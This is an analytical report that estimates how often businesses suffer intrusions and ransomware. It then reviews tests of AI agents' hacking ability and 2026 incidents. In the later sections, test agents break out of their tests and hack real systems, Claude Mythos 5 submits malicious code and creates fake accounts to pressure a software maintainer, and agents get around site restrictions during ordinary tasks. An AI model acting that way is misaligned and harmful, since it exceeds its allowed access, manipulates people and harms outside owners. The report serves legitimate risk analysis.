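The UK's technology department (DSIT) and Home Office survey businesses every year. For the latest edition, *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the research company Ipsos questioned a representative sample of 2,112 businesses in late 2025. It found that 43% of businesses had a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. This is much higher than the rate of intrusions, because the survey counts a phishing email (one sent to trick staff into opening something or giving something away) as an attack even if nobody falls for it. Just over half of the affected businesses had experienced only phishing.

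The survey equates the 43% with about 612,000 businesses, so the total must be about 1.42 million. Its other estimates can be divided by the same total:

| What happened in 12 months | Businesses | Share of 1.42 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any breach or attack | 612,000 | 43% |
| Any cyber crime | 267,000 | 19% |
| Any cyber crime other than phishing | 38,000 | 2.7% |
| Hacking (unauthorised access or account takeover) | 21,000 | 1.5% |
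| Ransomware | 9,000 | 0.6% |

Up to 7,000 of the 38,000 businesses may have had only a denial-of-service attack, which doesn't require breaking in. That leaves at least 31,000 with an intrusion, or 2.2% of all businesses. The survey separately counts break-ins that led to fraud, and 43,000 businesses suffered fraud after some kind of attack. Adding all 43,000 would raise the rate to 5.2%, but that is too high, since 45% of them traced the fraud to phishing. It seems reasonable to estimate that 2% to 5% of businesses a year have an intrusion that they notice.

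These are counts of businesses, and counting incidents instead would give a higher rate. The survey estimates 70,000 crimes other than phishing. Dividing that by 1.42 million businesses gives 4.9%, nearly twice the share of businesses that suffered such a crime, because some suffered several.

The 0.6% ransomware rate is based on only about 13 of the 2,112 businesses, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from 0.3% to 1.1%. If 0.6% a year is right and stays the same, a business has about a 6% chance of suffering ransomware within ten years. The risk seems to be higher for large businesses, 7% of which said ransomware had targeted their devices, compared with 1% of all businesses. But the survey reached only 155 large businesses, and "targeted" may include attacks that failed. The survey also misses attacks that businesses didn't notice or didn't want to admit, and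 small firms may notice fewer because they do less monitoring.

### What insurers' claims add

Insurers can calculate a rate because they know how many policies they have sold. Coalition, which insures more than 100,000 organisations in five countries, received ransomware claims on 0.32% of its policies in 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026). The rate for all claims, including those for payments sent to fraudsters, was 1.54%. This overall rate was 1.21% for businesses with less than $25 million in revenue and 5.72% for those with more than $100 million.

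The 0.32% is about half the UK survey's rate, though still within the survey's margin of error. Insured firms could be safer than average, since insurers can refuse careless applicants and Coalition sends its customers security alerts (Coalition, 2026). They could instead be at higher risk, if firms that expect attacks are more likely to buy insurance. Claims may also miss some attacks, because a firm may not bother to claim for a small loss.

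National totals are harder to interpret. Hinton (2026), in *Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows*, gives US regulators' figures of 56,323 claims and 5.84 million policies for 2025, or just under 1 claim per 100 policies. But 63% of those policies were small amounts of cyber cover added to other insurance. If none of these led to a claim, the rate for the rest would be 2.6 per 100. Claims rose by 20% in a year, but policies rose by 33%, so claims per policy fell by about 10%. Most smaller firms have no such policy, since estimates put the share that buy one at between 10% and 20%.

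The trend also depends on the size of the insured company. The insurer Chubb received about 10 claims per 100 policies from large companies in 2025, down from about 15 the year before (Insurance Journal, 2026). Claims became more frequent among small and midsize companies, according to *Average Cyber Insurance Losses Increase Despite Fewer Claims* (Coker, 2026).

### Complaints to the police and criminals' own lists

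The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 3,611 ransomware complaints and $32.3 million in losses. Most victims probably never file a complaint with the FBI's online centre, because at the UK survey's rate, 3,611 victims would correspond to about 570,000 businesses. That is well under half the UK's total, and the United States has far more. The count also leaves out victims who went directly to an FBI field office. The loss figure is even less complete, because it normally excludes lost business, staff time and repairs, and some victims report no amount. The Record puts the economic damage from a single attack, on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover, at more than $2.5 billion.

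Many ransomware gangs run leak sites, where they name victims who haven't paid and publish their stolen data. Security companies count the victims named on these sites. For the third quarter of 2026, GuidePoint counted 2,760 (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*), Check Point counted 2,830 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*) and Comparitech counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*).

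The totals for that quarter are close, but the trackers can disagree about the trend. Zscaler counted 7,366 victims from April 2025 to March 2026, 3% fewer than the year before (Hinton, 2026, *Ransomware Victim Counts Held Flat. The Stolen Data Didn't*). The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis recorded nearly 8,000 in calendar year 2025, a 50% increase (Poddar, 2026, *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*). An unusually busy first quarter of 2025 could explain both results, because Chainalysis counts that quarter in the later of the two years it compares and Zscaler counts it in the earlier.

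Nobody has a good count of the world's organisations to divide these numbers by. The lists are also incomplete. They contain nearly 8,000 names worldwide, fewer than the 9,000 victims the survey estimates among UK businesses alone. Even the low end of the survey's range, about 4,700, would be more than half of the worldwide listings. Most victims probably never appear on a leak site, and some of the survey's respondents probably described milder incidents as ransomware.

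Gangs often remove the names of victims who pay, so these victims are the most obvious gap in the data. In 2026 somebody leaked the Silent Ransom Group's internal chats. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the chats identified several victims who had paid to keep the incident quiet.

This gap can also distort the trend. In the third quarter of 2025, half of the 18 clients for whom GuidePoint handled a ransom negotiation paid. A year later, about 21% of 29 clients did. If all victims had changed in the same way, the share who refused would have risen from 50% to 79%, and the lists would have grown by 58% even with no increase in attacks. GuidePoint's count of listed victims grew by 75% over that year. Its client numbers are far too small to establish how much of that growth came from victims refusing to pay, but it could be a large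 part.

### Why "48% of breaches" doesn't mean 48% of firms

Verizon collects cases from police forces, forensic firms, law firms, insurers and others. Its 2026 report covers more than 22,000 breaches between November 2024 and October 2025. Attackers began 31% of them by exploiting a vulnerability and 13% by using stolen credentials, such as passwords. Ransomware was involved in 48% of the breaches.

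The 48% is ransomware's share of the breaches that reached Verizon's contributors. Suppose a country has 100,000 firms and intruders breach 1,000 of them in a year, 240 with ransomware. Ransomware stops work, so half of those victims (120 firms) call in investigators. The other 760 firms lose data with less disruption, and only 130 of them call investigators. The investigators' files cover 250 breaches, 48% of which involve ransomware. But ransomware's share of all breaches is 24%, and a firm's chance of suffering it that year is 0.24%, so treating the 48% as the yearly chance would overstate the risk by a factor of 200.

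A collection of cases is still the best of these sources for comparing how attackers get in. The five-factor chain covers only break-ins through a flaw, which made up 31% of the breaches Verizon studied.

| Source | Ransomware figure | Yearly chance | Who is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DSIT and Home Office | About 9,000 UK businesses | 0.6% | Firms that didn't notice or wouldn't say |
| Coalition | Claims on 0.32% of policies | 0.3% | Uninsured firms and small losses |
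| FBI | 3,611 complaints in 2025 | Unknown | Victims who didn't file a complaint |
| GuidePoint | 2,760 listed victims, third quarter of 2026 | Unknown | Most victims who paid |
| Verizon | 48% of over 22,000 breaches | Unknown | Breaches that no contributor saw |

### More attacks, but not more income

Chainalysis traces ransom payments in cryptocurrency. Its report, *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, puts them at $820 million for 2025, about 8% less than in 2024, while the number of claimed attacks rose by 50%. The 8% fall may disappear as Chainalysis identifies more payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports that the 2025 total will probably approach or exceed $900 million, compared with about $890 million in 2024. Even at $900 million, attackers' income per claimed victim would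 have fallen by about a third.

All these totals are probably too low. Marrinan (2026) explains in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* that blockchain analysts report only what they can prove with more than 99% accuracy. If they miss about the same share each year, the trend is still right.

Income didn't rise with the number of claimed attacks mainly because most victims refuse to pay. Estimates of how many pay, and how much, vary with whose cases they include:

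| Source | Period | Share who paid | Payment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verizon | November 2024 to October 2025 | 31% | Median $139,875 |
| Chainalysis | 2025 | 28% | Median nearly $60,000 |
| Coalition | 2025 | 14% | Mean $355,000 |
| GuidePoint | Third quarter of 2026 | 21% | Mean $321,000 |
| Coveware | Third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | Median $400,000 |

The 28% figure comes from TechRadar's *Ransomware payments drop to record low, even as attacks surge*. Chainalysis can see payments from any victim, including small firms that deal with the gang themselves. Coveware and GuidePoint see victims who hired a specialist, and GuidePoint says its cases tend to be severe. GuidePoint's mean is based on about six payments. Coveware's figures also vary widely between quarters. In one quarter its median rose by 167% while its mean fell by 45%, so a single quarter of either is weak evidence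 of a trend.

### What criminals need besides access

If access to victims were the main thing holding criminals back, it should be expensive. Brokers break into organisations and sell the access to ransomware gangs. Poddar reports that the price fell from $1,427 in 2023 to $439 in 2026. If 28% of victims pay and a typical payment is $60,000, each victim that a gang extorts brings in about $16,800 on average, or 38 times the price of access. Either most purchased access leads nowhere, or the rest of the work is expensive. (The price may also have fallen because brokers now sell access to smaller firms.)

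Much of that work takes skilled people. A gang has to find the valuable data, copy it and, if it wants to lock the machines, spread its software across the network. Coveware calls this last step costly and labour-intensive, and reports that groups such as Silent Ransom now skip it and extort victims using stolen data alone. Skipping it saves labour, but Silent Ransom still spends time studying lawyers' profiles and telephoning them to get in. One large travel company told the UK survey about callers who nearly obtained half a million pounds after researching one person for 12 months.

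The gang then has to persuade the victim to pay. Coalition's customers who met a ransom demand paid $355,000 on average, after initial demands of about $873,000. A victim with working backups can restore its machines, so the gang can offer only a promise to delete the stolen data, which nobody can verify.

The Cl0p gang's history shows that breaking into many organisations can bring in little money. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) describes how Cl0p buys a zero-day exploit for widely used business software, steals data from as many organisations as possible before anyone notices, and then extorts each one. Coveware estimates that close to 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021, which probably earned Cl0p tens of millions of dollars. In its latest campaign, against the engineering software Windchill, Cl0p had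 named about 71 victims by late September 2026, and GuidePoint had not confirmed any payments.

Gangs also have to launder the money, which costs them something but doesn't seem to limit how many ransoms they can collect. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. Ransom payments were about 1% of that, so the laundering services could presumably handle many more.

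### Why most weak systems go unattacked in a given year

The yearly rates of intrusion and ransomware are far lower than the shares of organisations with known flaws. In 2020, 36% of the German hospitals and operating companies in one study had at least one vulnerable internet-facing service. In December 2026, around 60% of Germany's reachable Exchange servers lacked an important fix. Yet only 2% to 5% of UK businesses notice an intrusion in a year, and about 0.3% to 0.6% suffer ransomware. These figures cover different countries, years and kinds of organisation, and some of the flaws are hard to exploit, but the gap is too large for these factors to explain all of it.

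One possible explanation is that many intrusions go unnoticed, and some certainly do. When a broker offers access for sale, the victim usually doesn't know about the intrusion yet. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* reports that half of ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak had it within 95 days before the attack, so a stranger can hold a working password for months. But if attackers had broken into 36% of UK businesses and only 2% to 5% of businesses had noticed, about nine in ten victims would be unaware. That many unaware victims is hard to rule out for silent spying or hijacked cameras. Unnoticed intrusions can't explain the low rate of ransomware, though, because a gang that wants money has to tell the victim.

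A shortage of attackers explains more. GuidePoint counted 112 active groups in the third quarter of 2026, and two of them, The Gentlemen and Qilin, claimed about a quarter of the victims. Those two averaged about 115 victims a month each, while the other 110 averaged about 19 each over the whole quarter. Qilin also topped Cisco Talos's 2025 ranking, having listed more than 40 victims in every month except January. If a tenth of the UK's 1.42 million businesses had a flaw these groups could use, all 112 groups together would need almost 13 years to list them all as victims at their third-quarter pace, even if they attacked nobody else.

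More people could take up ransomware, since access is cheap and there are plenty of weak targets. They probably don't because many of the remaining targets aren't worth the work. A small firm can't pay much, and most victims pay nothing. The number of groups is a poor guide to the number of criminals. Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*, reports another count, a record 89 groups, but warns that this doesn't necessarily mean more people are involved.

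Coalition's largest customers claim nearly five times as often as its smallest, which fits this explanation. But large companies have more machines and staff to attack, probably far more than five times as many, so each of their machines may be safer than a small firm's. The higher rate is only weak evidence that attackers choose the richest targets.

The shortage of attackers and the lack of profit are closely linked, because the cost of labour determines which victims are worth attacking. Suppose each attack takes $10,000 of work and one victim in four pays. The gang breaks even only if those who pay give an average of $40,000. If AI agents cut the cost of an attack to $1,000, the break-even payment drops to $4,000, and many more small firms become worth attacking. GuidePoint expects such a change, and advises insurers and others to revisit models that treat an attacker's effort as a limit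 on attacks. The figures for 2025 suggest that criminals' income wouldn't necessarily grow as fast as the number of attacks.

For the same reason, the yearly rate can't be used as e, the share of attempts that succeed. A ransomware rate of 0.6% could mean that criminals attack 1% of firms and succeed against 60% of those, or that they attack every firm and almost always fail. The evidence on labour and profit suggests the first is more likely. An attacker who wants control of machines rather than money also has no ransom to negotiate or launder, so today's low rates are a poor guide to how many machines such an attacker could take.

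## Reading tests of what AI agents can break into

Intrusion rates depend on both how often criminals try and how often they succeed. Researchers can separate the two in tests because they know how many attempts an AI agent made and against which machines. Tests are therefore the most direct evidence on e, the share of attempts that succeed against machines with an unfixed flaw. But researchers also choose the machines, and they usually leave out the security staff and alarms that an attacker might meet outside the test.

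The simplest tests give the agent one program with one known flaw. Others put the flaw on a server and leave the agent to find it, or simulate a whole company network. A few use a real system whose owner has agreed to the test. Scores from different kinds of test can't be compared, and some don't measure e at all.

### One flaw in a prepared program

In the ExploitBench test, a model is given a vulnerability and must develop a complete working exploit for it, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in autumn 2026, has a perfect score on the test (Gooding, in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*).

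For flaws like those in ExploitBench, writing the exploit therefore no longer limits e. But e can still be below 100%, because the exploit also has to work with each machine's settings and defences. The first PHP2Shell exploits came quickly, but known successes against real targets did not. A perfect score also leaves no room for improvement, so ExploitBench can't show whether a later model is better.

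Many older tests hide a "flag", a short piece of text, and count how often the agent finds it. If the answers are online, a model may have seen them in training. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) describes a study that compared the same agent on old challenges and in live competitions. The study found 71 cases where the agent recalled a flag instead of solving the challenge. Without those cases, the mean success rate was 29% lower.

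Scores also depend heavily on what the researchers tell the model. In an early test by Fang and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 exploited 87% of 15 known flaws when it had the CVE descriptions and 7% when it didn't. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so neither figure is a guide to current models, but the gap is a good reason to check how much help an agent had before using its score.

The security company Irregular has a harder test, FrontierCyber, in which the model has to find new flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates from September 2026:

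| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the difficulty labels only roughly match what is hard for a model. The 39% is a share of challenges, not the chance of breaking into a particular machine. In the chain, finding a new flaw raises e above zero for the machines that have that flaw, as it did with PHP2Shell.

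### A prepared server with no hints

The 69.3% success rate that Tech Times reported comes from *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems* (Luo, Dai and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave agents based on 19 models a server's address and told them to take control of the server, without saying what it ran or what was wrong with it.

They built 300 servers, ten for each of 30 known flaws. Every server ran one vulnerable program. Half also ran one up-to-date program with no known flaw, and the other half ran three, so the agent had to work out which program to attack. The up-to-date programs came from a list of the 14 most common on the internet.

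All 30 flaws let an attacker run code on the server, and all are in open-source software, such as the website system Drupal and the database Redis. Their CVE numbers run from 2015 to 2025, and half are from 2020 or earlier. Luo and colleagues kept only flaws they could reproduce reliably.

The agents had ordinary scanning tools and a library of ready-made exploits. Each attempt ended after about 40 minutes or 40 steps. An agent passed if it could run commands on the server in at least one of three attempts. These are the results for four of the models:

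| Model | Released | With one safe program | With three safe programs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | November 2025 | 69.3% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 68.0% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 12.0% | 10.7% |

The 69.3% covers only the 150 simpler servers, but the model's average over all 300 is almost the same, at 69.0%. The extra programs on the remaining servers made little difference to the other models' scores either. The mean score across all 19 models was 38.9% on the simpler servers and 36.2% on the others.

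The 69.3% success rate counts every server an agent broke into at least once in three attempts, so the rate for a single attempt is probably lower. It would be about 33% if every server were equally hard. It could be anywhere from 23%, if the agent succeeded exactly once on each server it broke into, to 69%, if it succeeded every time on those servers. An attacker can also try three times, but each extra attempt takes time and gives the owner another chance to notice.

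The 150 servers also have only 30 different flaws among them. Five servers share each flaw, and an agent without a suitable exploit is likely to fail on all five. The paper's confidence intervals treat the servers as separate tests, which would give the best score a margin of about 7 percentage points either way. If success depended only on the flaw, there would effectively be 30 tests, and the margin would be about 17 points.

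If an estimate uses 69% for e, its f must count the same kind of flaw that the 69% was measured on. Suppose that, of a million reachable servers, 200,000 lack some patch but only 20,000 have a well-known flaw that lets a stranger run code. Going by the test score, an agent could break into about 13,800 of the 20,000. Multiplying 69% by the 200,000 would give 138,000, which is ten times too many.

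### Whether 69% is too high or too low

Luo and colleagues point out that real networks often have honeypots and active defences, which would change the success rates. Their test servers had standard operating system protections, but nobody was monitoring the servers. The score also covers only the first server, so it doesn't show whether an agent could move on to the rest of a network or spread by itself.

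The lack of defenders in these tests may matter less than it seems. A real server that still has a flaw from 2015 probably has an inattentive owner, so perhaps nobody is watching it either. But a firewall or hosting company could still block a well-known exploit without the owner doing anything.

The reasons to think the score is too low for current models are stronger. The newest model in the study came out in December 2025, and models with greater general ability succeeded more often. The correlation between success rate and score on LiveBench, a broad test of language models, was 0.89 on the simpler servers and 0.83 on the others.

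The causes of failure also suggest this. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to the tools and 42% to the model's misuse of them. In one case, the library had no exploit for the flaw. In another, the scanning tool couldn't identify the program a website was running, and the agent ran out of time guessing. A newer model that can write its own exploits could get around the gap in the library.

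For the same reason, an agent can exploit a flaw it didn't learn about in training. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, whose training data ended in January 2025, exploited a flaw published in April 2025 because the library contained an exploit for it. Luo and colleagues call the flaw "previously unseen and unknown" to the model, but it was not a zero-day, and an owner could have patched it.

For an attacker using a model from late 2026 against neglected servers with this kind of flaw, 69% therefore seems more likely to be too low than too high. The test included no servers whose owners patch promptly, so we can infer little from it about them.

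*How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) doesn't report what its attempts cost, but it cites an earlier agent, RapidPen, that succeeded against 60% of practice machines at $0.30 to $0.60 per run. That works out to $0.50 to $1 per success. If attempts on real servers cost the same, a million of them would cost $300,000 to $600,000, which a government and some criminal gangs could afford.

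### A simulated company network

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks and defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds ranges to test how far a model can get without human help.

Most of the scores from AISI's earlier ranges are evidence about h, the share of successes that give lasting or wide control, not about e. It describes those ranges as small, undefended networks where the attacker already has initial access. Completing one shows that a model can get from one foothold to control of the network. Using these scores for e would treat the first break-in as certain.

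These are AISI's main results from 2026:

| Range | Model | Reported | Runs completed successfully |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (newer version) | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

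In April, an earlier version of Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. GPT-6 Astra has one run fewer than GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range. In the other ranges, experts built in a route for the attacker, so solving one shows only that a model can find a planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says that Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Its designers considered the likely attacks and put the design through a security review (AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026)). To solve it, the models had to find weaknesses that the designers hadn't intended to leave.

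Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching the runs. It is hard to judge how much either mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, so not every capable model could break in.

Twelve successes in 12 runs are good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra can break this network reliably. If its true success rate were 78%, it would have only about a one in 20 chance of succeeding in all 12. But every run used the same network, so the results don't show what share of company networks the model could break. If it could always break half of them and never the other half, it would still succeed in all 12 runs on a network from the first half.

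The lack of defenders matters more in tests on networks than in tests on a single server, because getting control of a network takes many steps and each one may set off an alarm. AISI says its ranges before Zero Energy lacked active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts, among other features. An agent in such a test loses nothing by setting off alarms. In a company with security staff, the same behaviour might get it removed from the network within hours, which would lower h even if e stayed the same.

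The cost of an attack is unlikely to protect many companies. The quickest run took GPT-6.2 Astra 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing, according to Thesis9. By comparison, criminals paid about $439 in 2026 for access to one organisation. The $50 estimate covers only the fastest run and excludes choosing a victim or negotiating a ransom, but it suggests that breaking in could become a small part of a gang's expenses.

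The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

### What difference safeguards make

AISI turned off the models' cyber safeguards, which are meant to stop users from getting help with attacks. The scores therefore measure what the models can do without safeguards, and a member of the public using GPT-6.2 Astra would probably get less help. The scores better reflect what OpenAI, or a thief who stole the model, could do with it.

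Safeguards offer much less protection when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can then download the model and remove its safeguards. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compares a Chinese model whose weights were published in November with an Anthropic model from June. The two did about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range.

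In July AISI estimated that published models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber ability, and it says the gap has broadly held. If the gap continues, a model that anyone can download would match GPT-6.2 Astra by about the middle of 2027. For attacks after that date, commercial models' refusal to help isn't a good reason to lower e.

### A real system, tested with permission

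A real system is a better test than a range because it contains mistakes that nobody planned, and testing it can also produce findings useful to its owner. AISI came close to such a test when it had various models look for mistaken settings in its own cloud platform. Over two weeks, its engineering and security teams worked with the models and found several real problems, which they fixed.

The teams used a staging version of the platform, a copy for trying out changes, so the models couldn't disrupt the live one. This protected AISI's work but also removed some of the difficulties of a live network, such as other people using it. The number of problems found can't be turned into e, because some mistaken settings are no use to an outsider and nobody knows how many problems both the models and the staff missed.

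The same difficulty arises in comparing agents with professional testers. Counting reported flaws isn't enough, because some reports will be wrong. Suppose an agent reports 20 flaws and the owner confirms 12 of them, while a professional reports ten and the owner confirms nine. The agent has found more real flaws, but it has also wasted the owner's time with eight false reports, compared with the professional's one. False reports would matter less to an attacker, who can try another machine after a failed attempt.

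The comparison is also fair only if the agent and the professionals work on the same network with the same permissions. Professionals usually have to avoid disrupting the business, and the owner may have told them which machines to leave alone. Even if an agent beats them at finding flaws under those rules, the owner has agreed to the search, so the result is weaker evidence about an attack on an owner who would try to stop it.

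### Test agents that reached outside systems

In 2026 several developers found that their agents had gone beyond the test machines and reached other people's. Nobody designed these incidents to measure a success rate, and they are separate from attacks directed by criminals or governments. But the owners of those other machines hadn't prepared for them, a condition no laboratory test reproduces.

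The most serious known case was at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI says the case involved a combination of its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not released, and that these models were responsible. OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse cyber tasks for the test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

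OpenAI's agents had also exploited a zero-day in Artifactory, a tool for storing software, to reach the internet, so at least some of their methods were advanced. Hugging Face noticed and contained the intrusion, so the agents got in but didn't keep control. In the chain, these systems count as successes under e but not as lasting successes under h.

Other systems were much easier to reach. In the same incident, the agents used publicly exposed login details to get into four accounts on four other services (eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026)). In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had reached 12 more websites. One was an FBI database of public crime figures, and somebody had left an access key for it on a code-sharing page. The researchers who found this said the agents had got around restrictions on automated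 visitors but hadn't hacked a private FBI database.

On 1 October OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing. Sabin also reports that AI companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which models had gone outside the bounds of their tests. Neither number is a count of break-ins, because the agents may not have accessed the systems of every organisation notified, and in many of the newly reported cases they were using public databases and websites.

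In the weeks after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems in testing, as OpenAI's had. In October Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also tried to break into government websites (Moon (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*).

### Hacking attempts during ordinary tasks

The research group Transluce and the security company Corridor looked for traces of AI agents in the public records of web services that the agents had used to get around restrictions. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports three hacking attempts in May and June, against a university's digital library, a public data site and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. The agents were looking for ordinary data and tried to hack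 the sites after other methods failed.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) described two more attempts. On 17 June, agents sent over 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, apparently to look up school statistics. The requests included one simple hacking attempt, which failed. The statistics matched a question in a public test of web searching, so the agents were probably being graded on finding the answer.

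The other attempt was on Library and Archives Canada, during the search for old divorce records. Of 899 requests, 13 (1.4%) contained an attack. Cable and colleagues don't confidently attribute these to OpenAI. In both cases, counting every request as an attempted attack would greatly overstate how often the agents attacked.

Transluce has found milder behaviour in other companies' models. A 14 October post in its *Incident Investigations* reports that MiniMax, GLM and Grok models tried to get past the US Environmental Protection Agency's registration and robot checks while answering test questions. The post did not establish that any of them succeeded.

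The public records showed no successful break-in at any of the five sites that agents tried to hack. But on 23 September, the day the first report came out, Australia's prime minister announced that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. *OpenAI Agents Probed Websites for Vulnerabilities While Fetching Public Data* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that one agent had gained unauthorised access to non-public information. Cable and colleagues had warned that their records were incomplete and could have missed successful attempts. The five sites may also have had no flaw to exploit. The apparent failures are therefore poor evidence of a low success rate.

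### The UK institute's own incident

AISI also lost control of a test in July. It had given agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access to act against real systems and people outside their task (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

The institute's later *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says the model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted.

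This attempt relied on the maintainer accepting the code rather than on a flaw in a server. If the maintainer had accepted it, everyone who installed the next version could have received the code, including people with no reachable machines and no missing patches. The chain covers neither this route nor stolen passwords.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. The limits make a repeat less likely, but they may make the tests less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet.

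### What rudimentary methods imply

Jack Cable's description of the hacks as "quite rudimentary" applies to the ones that Transluce and Corridor studied, but not to the zero-day in Artifactory. For the simpler cases, it suggests that the weakness was mostly in the systems the agents reached, since an exposed key, for example, works for anyone who finds it.

A login with an exposed key is therefore evidence about how many owners leave keys exposed, so it belongs in the separate run of the chain for stolen passwords. Better models would let agents find and try more keys, but would not make any given key more likely to work.

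The agents may also have been capable of more than the simple methods they used. An agent looking for school statistics has little reason to use its best exploit, and may stop once it finds the answer somewhere else. The incidents show which systems agents could reach with little effort, but newer models can get much further when their task is to break in, as Zero Energy shows.

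## Reading the record of attacks carried out with AI agents

In a real attack, unlike in a test, usually only the attacker knows about every attempt. Each victim sees only the attempts on its own machines, and may not notice those that fail. But in several cases from 2026, investigators found the attackers' own files, which list failures as well as successes. These files are the closest thing to test results for AI agents attacking machines whose owners never agreed to a test.

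### The PaperCut campaign, stage by stage

The fullest record comes from attacks on PaperCut, software that schools and offices use to manage printing. Many organisations run it on their own server, which usually belongs to the same Windows domain as their other machines. SC Media reported that PaperCut issued emergency patches on 27 August 2026 for flaws that attackers were already exploiting. Used together, two flaws let a stranger run code on the server without logging in.

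Four days later, an attacker who probably speaks Russian started using AI to build exploits for them. GreyNoise, a company that watches attackers through decoy machines, had been tracking the attacker's internet address since early July. Blackpoint, another security company, had contained a break-in that its *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* traces to the same address. A publicly accessible web directory at that address held the attacker's tools, target lists and notes.

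| Stage | Number | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Addresses on the broadest list | 4,107 | Blackpoint |
| Targets passed to the campaign tool on 1 September | 517 | Blackpoint |
| Servers compromised | At least 440 | GreyNoise |
| Credentials taken | 280 | GreyNoise |
| Deeper Windows or domain secrets taken | 147 | GreyNoise |
| Domain administrator control | 12 | GreyNoise |

GreyNoise identified 395 organisations in 48 countries that owned compromised servers. Nearly half of the servers (204) were in education, probably because many of PaperCut's customers are schools and universities.

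### Which of the ratios mean something

The stages don't all come from one list, so each number can't always be read as a share of the one above it. The 4,107 addresses are the least useful starting point, because Blackpoint could not tell how the attacker had compiled them, and the attacker merged them with other lists and rebuilt the result several times. Many of the addresses may have belonged to patched servers or to machines that didn't run PaperCut. So the 11% from dividing 440 by 4,107 is not a success rate.

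Dividing 440 by 517 gives 85%, which is closer to e, the share of attempts that succeed against machines with the flaw. The tools had a lightweight check for whether a server was running PaperCut, so the attacker could save the full attack for likely targets. But 517 is the number of servers in the first full run, and the attacker kept adding more afterwards. If 50 of the 440 compromised servers were added later, the rate for the original 517 would be 75%. The 85% could also be too low, because any patched servers among the 517 should be excluded, which would raise the estimate of e.

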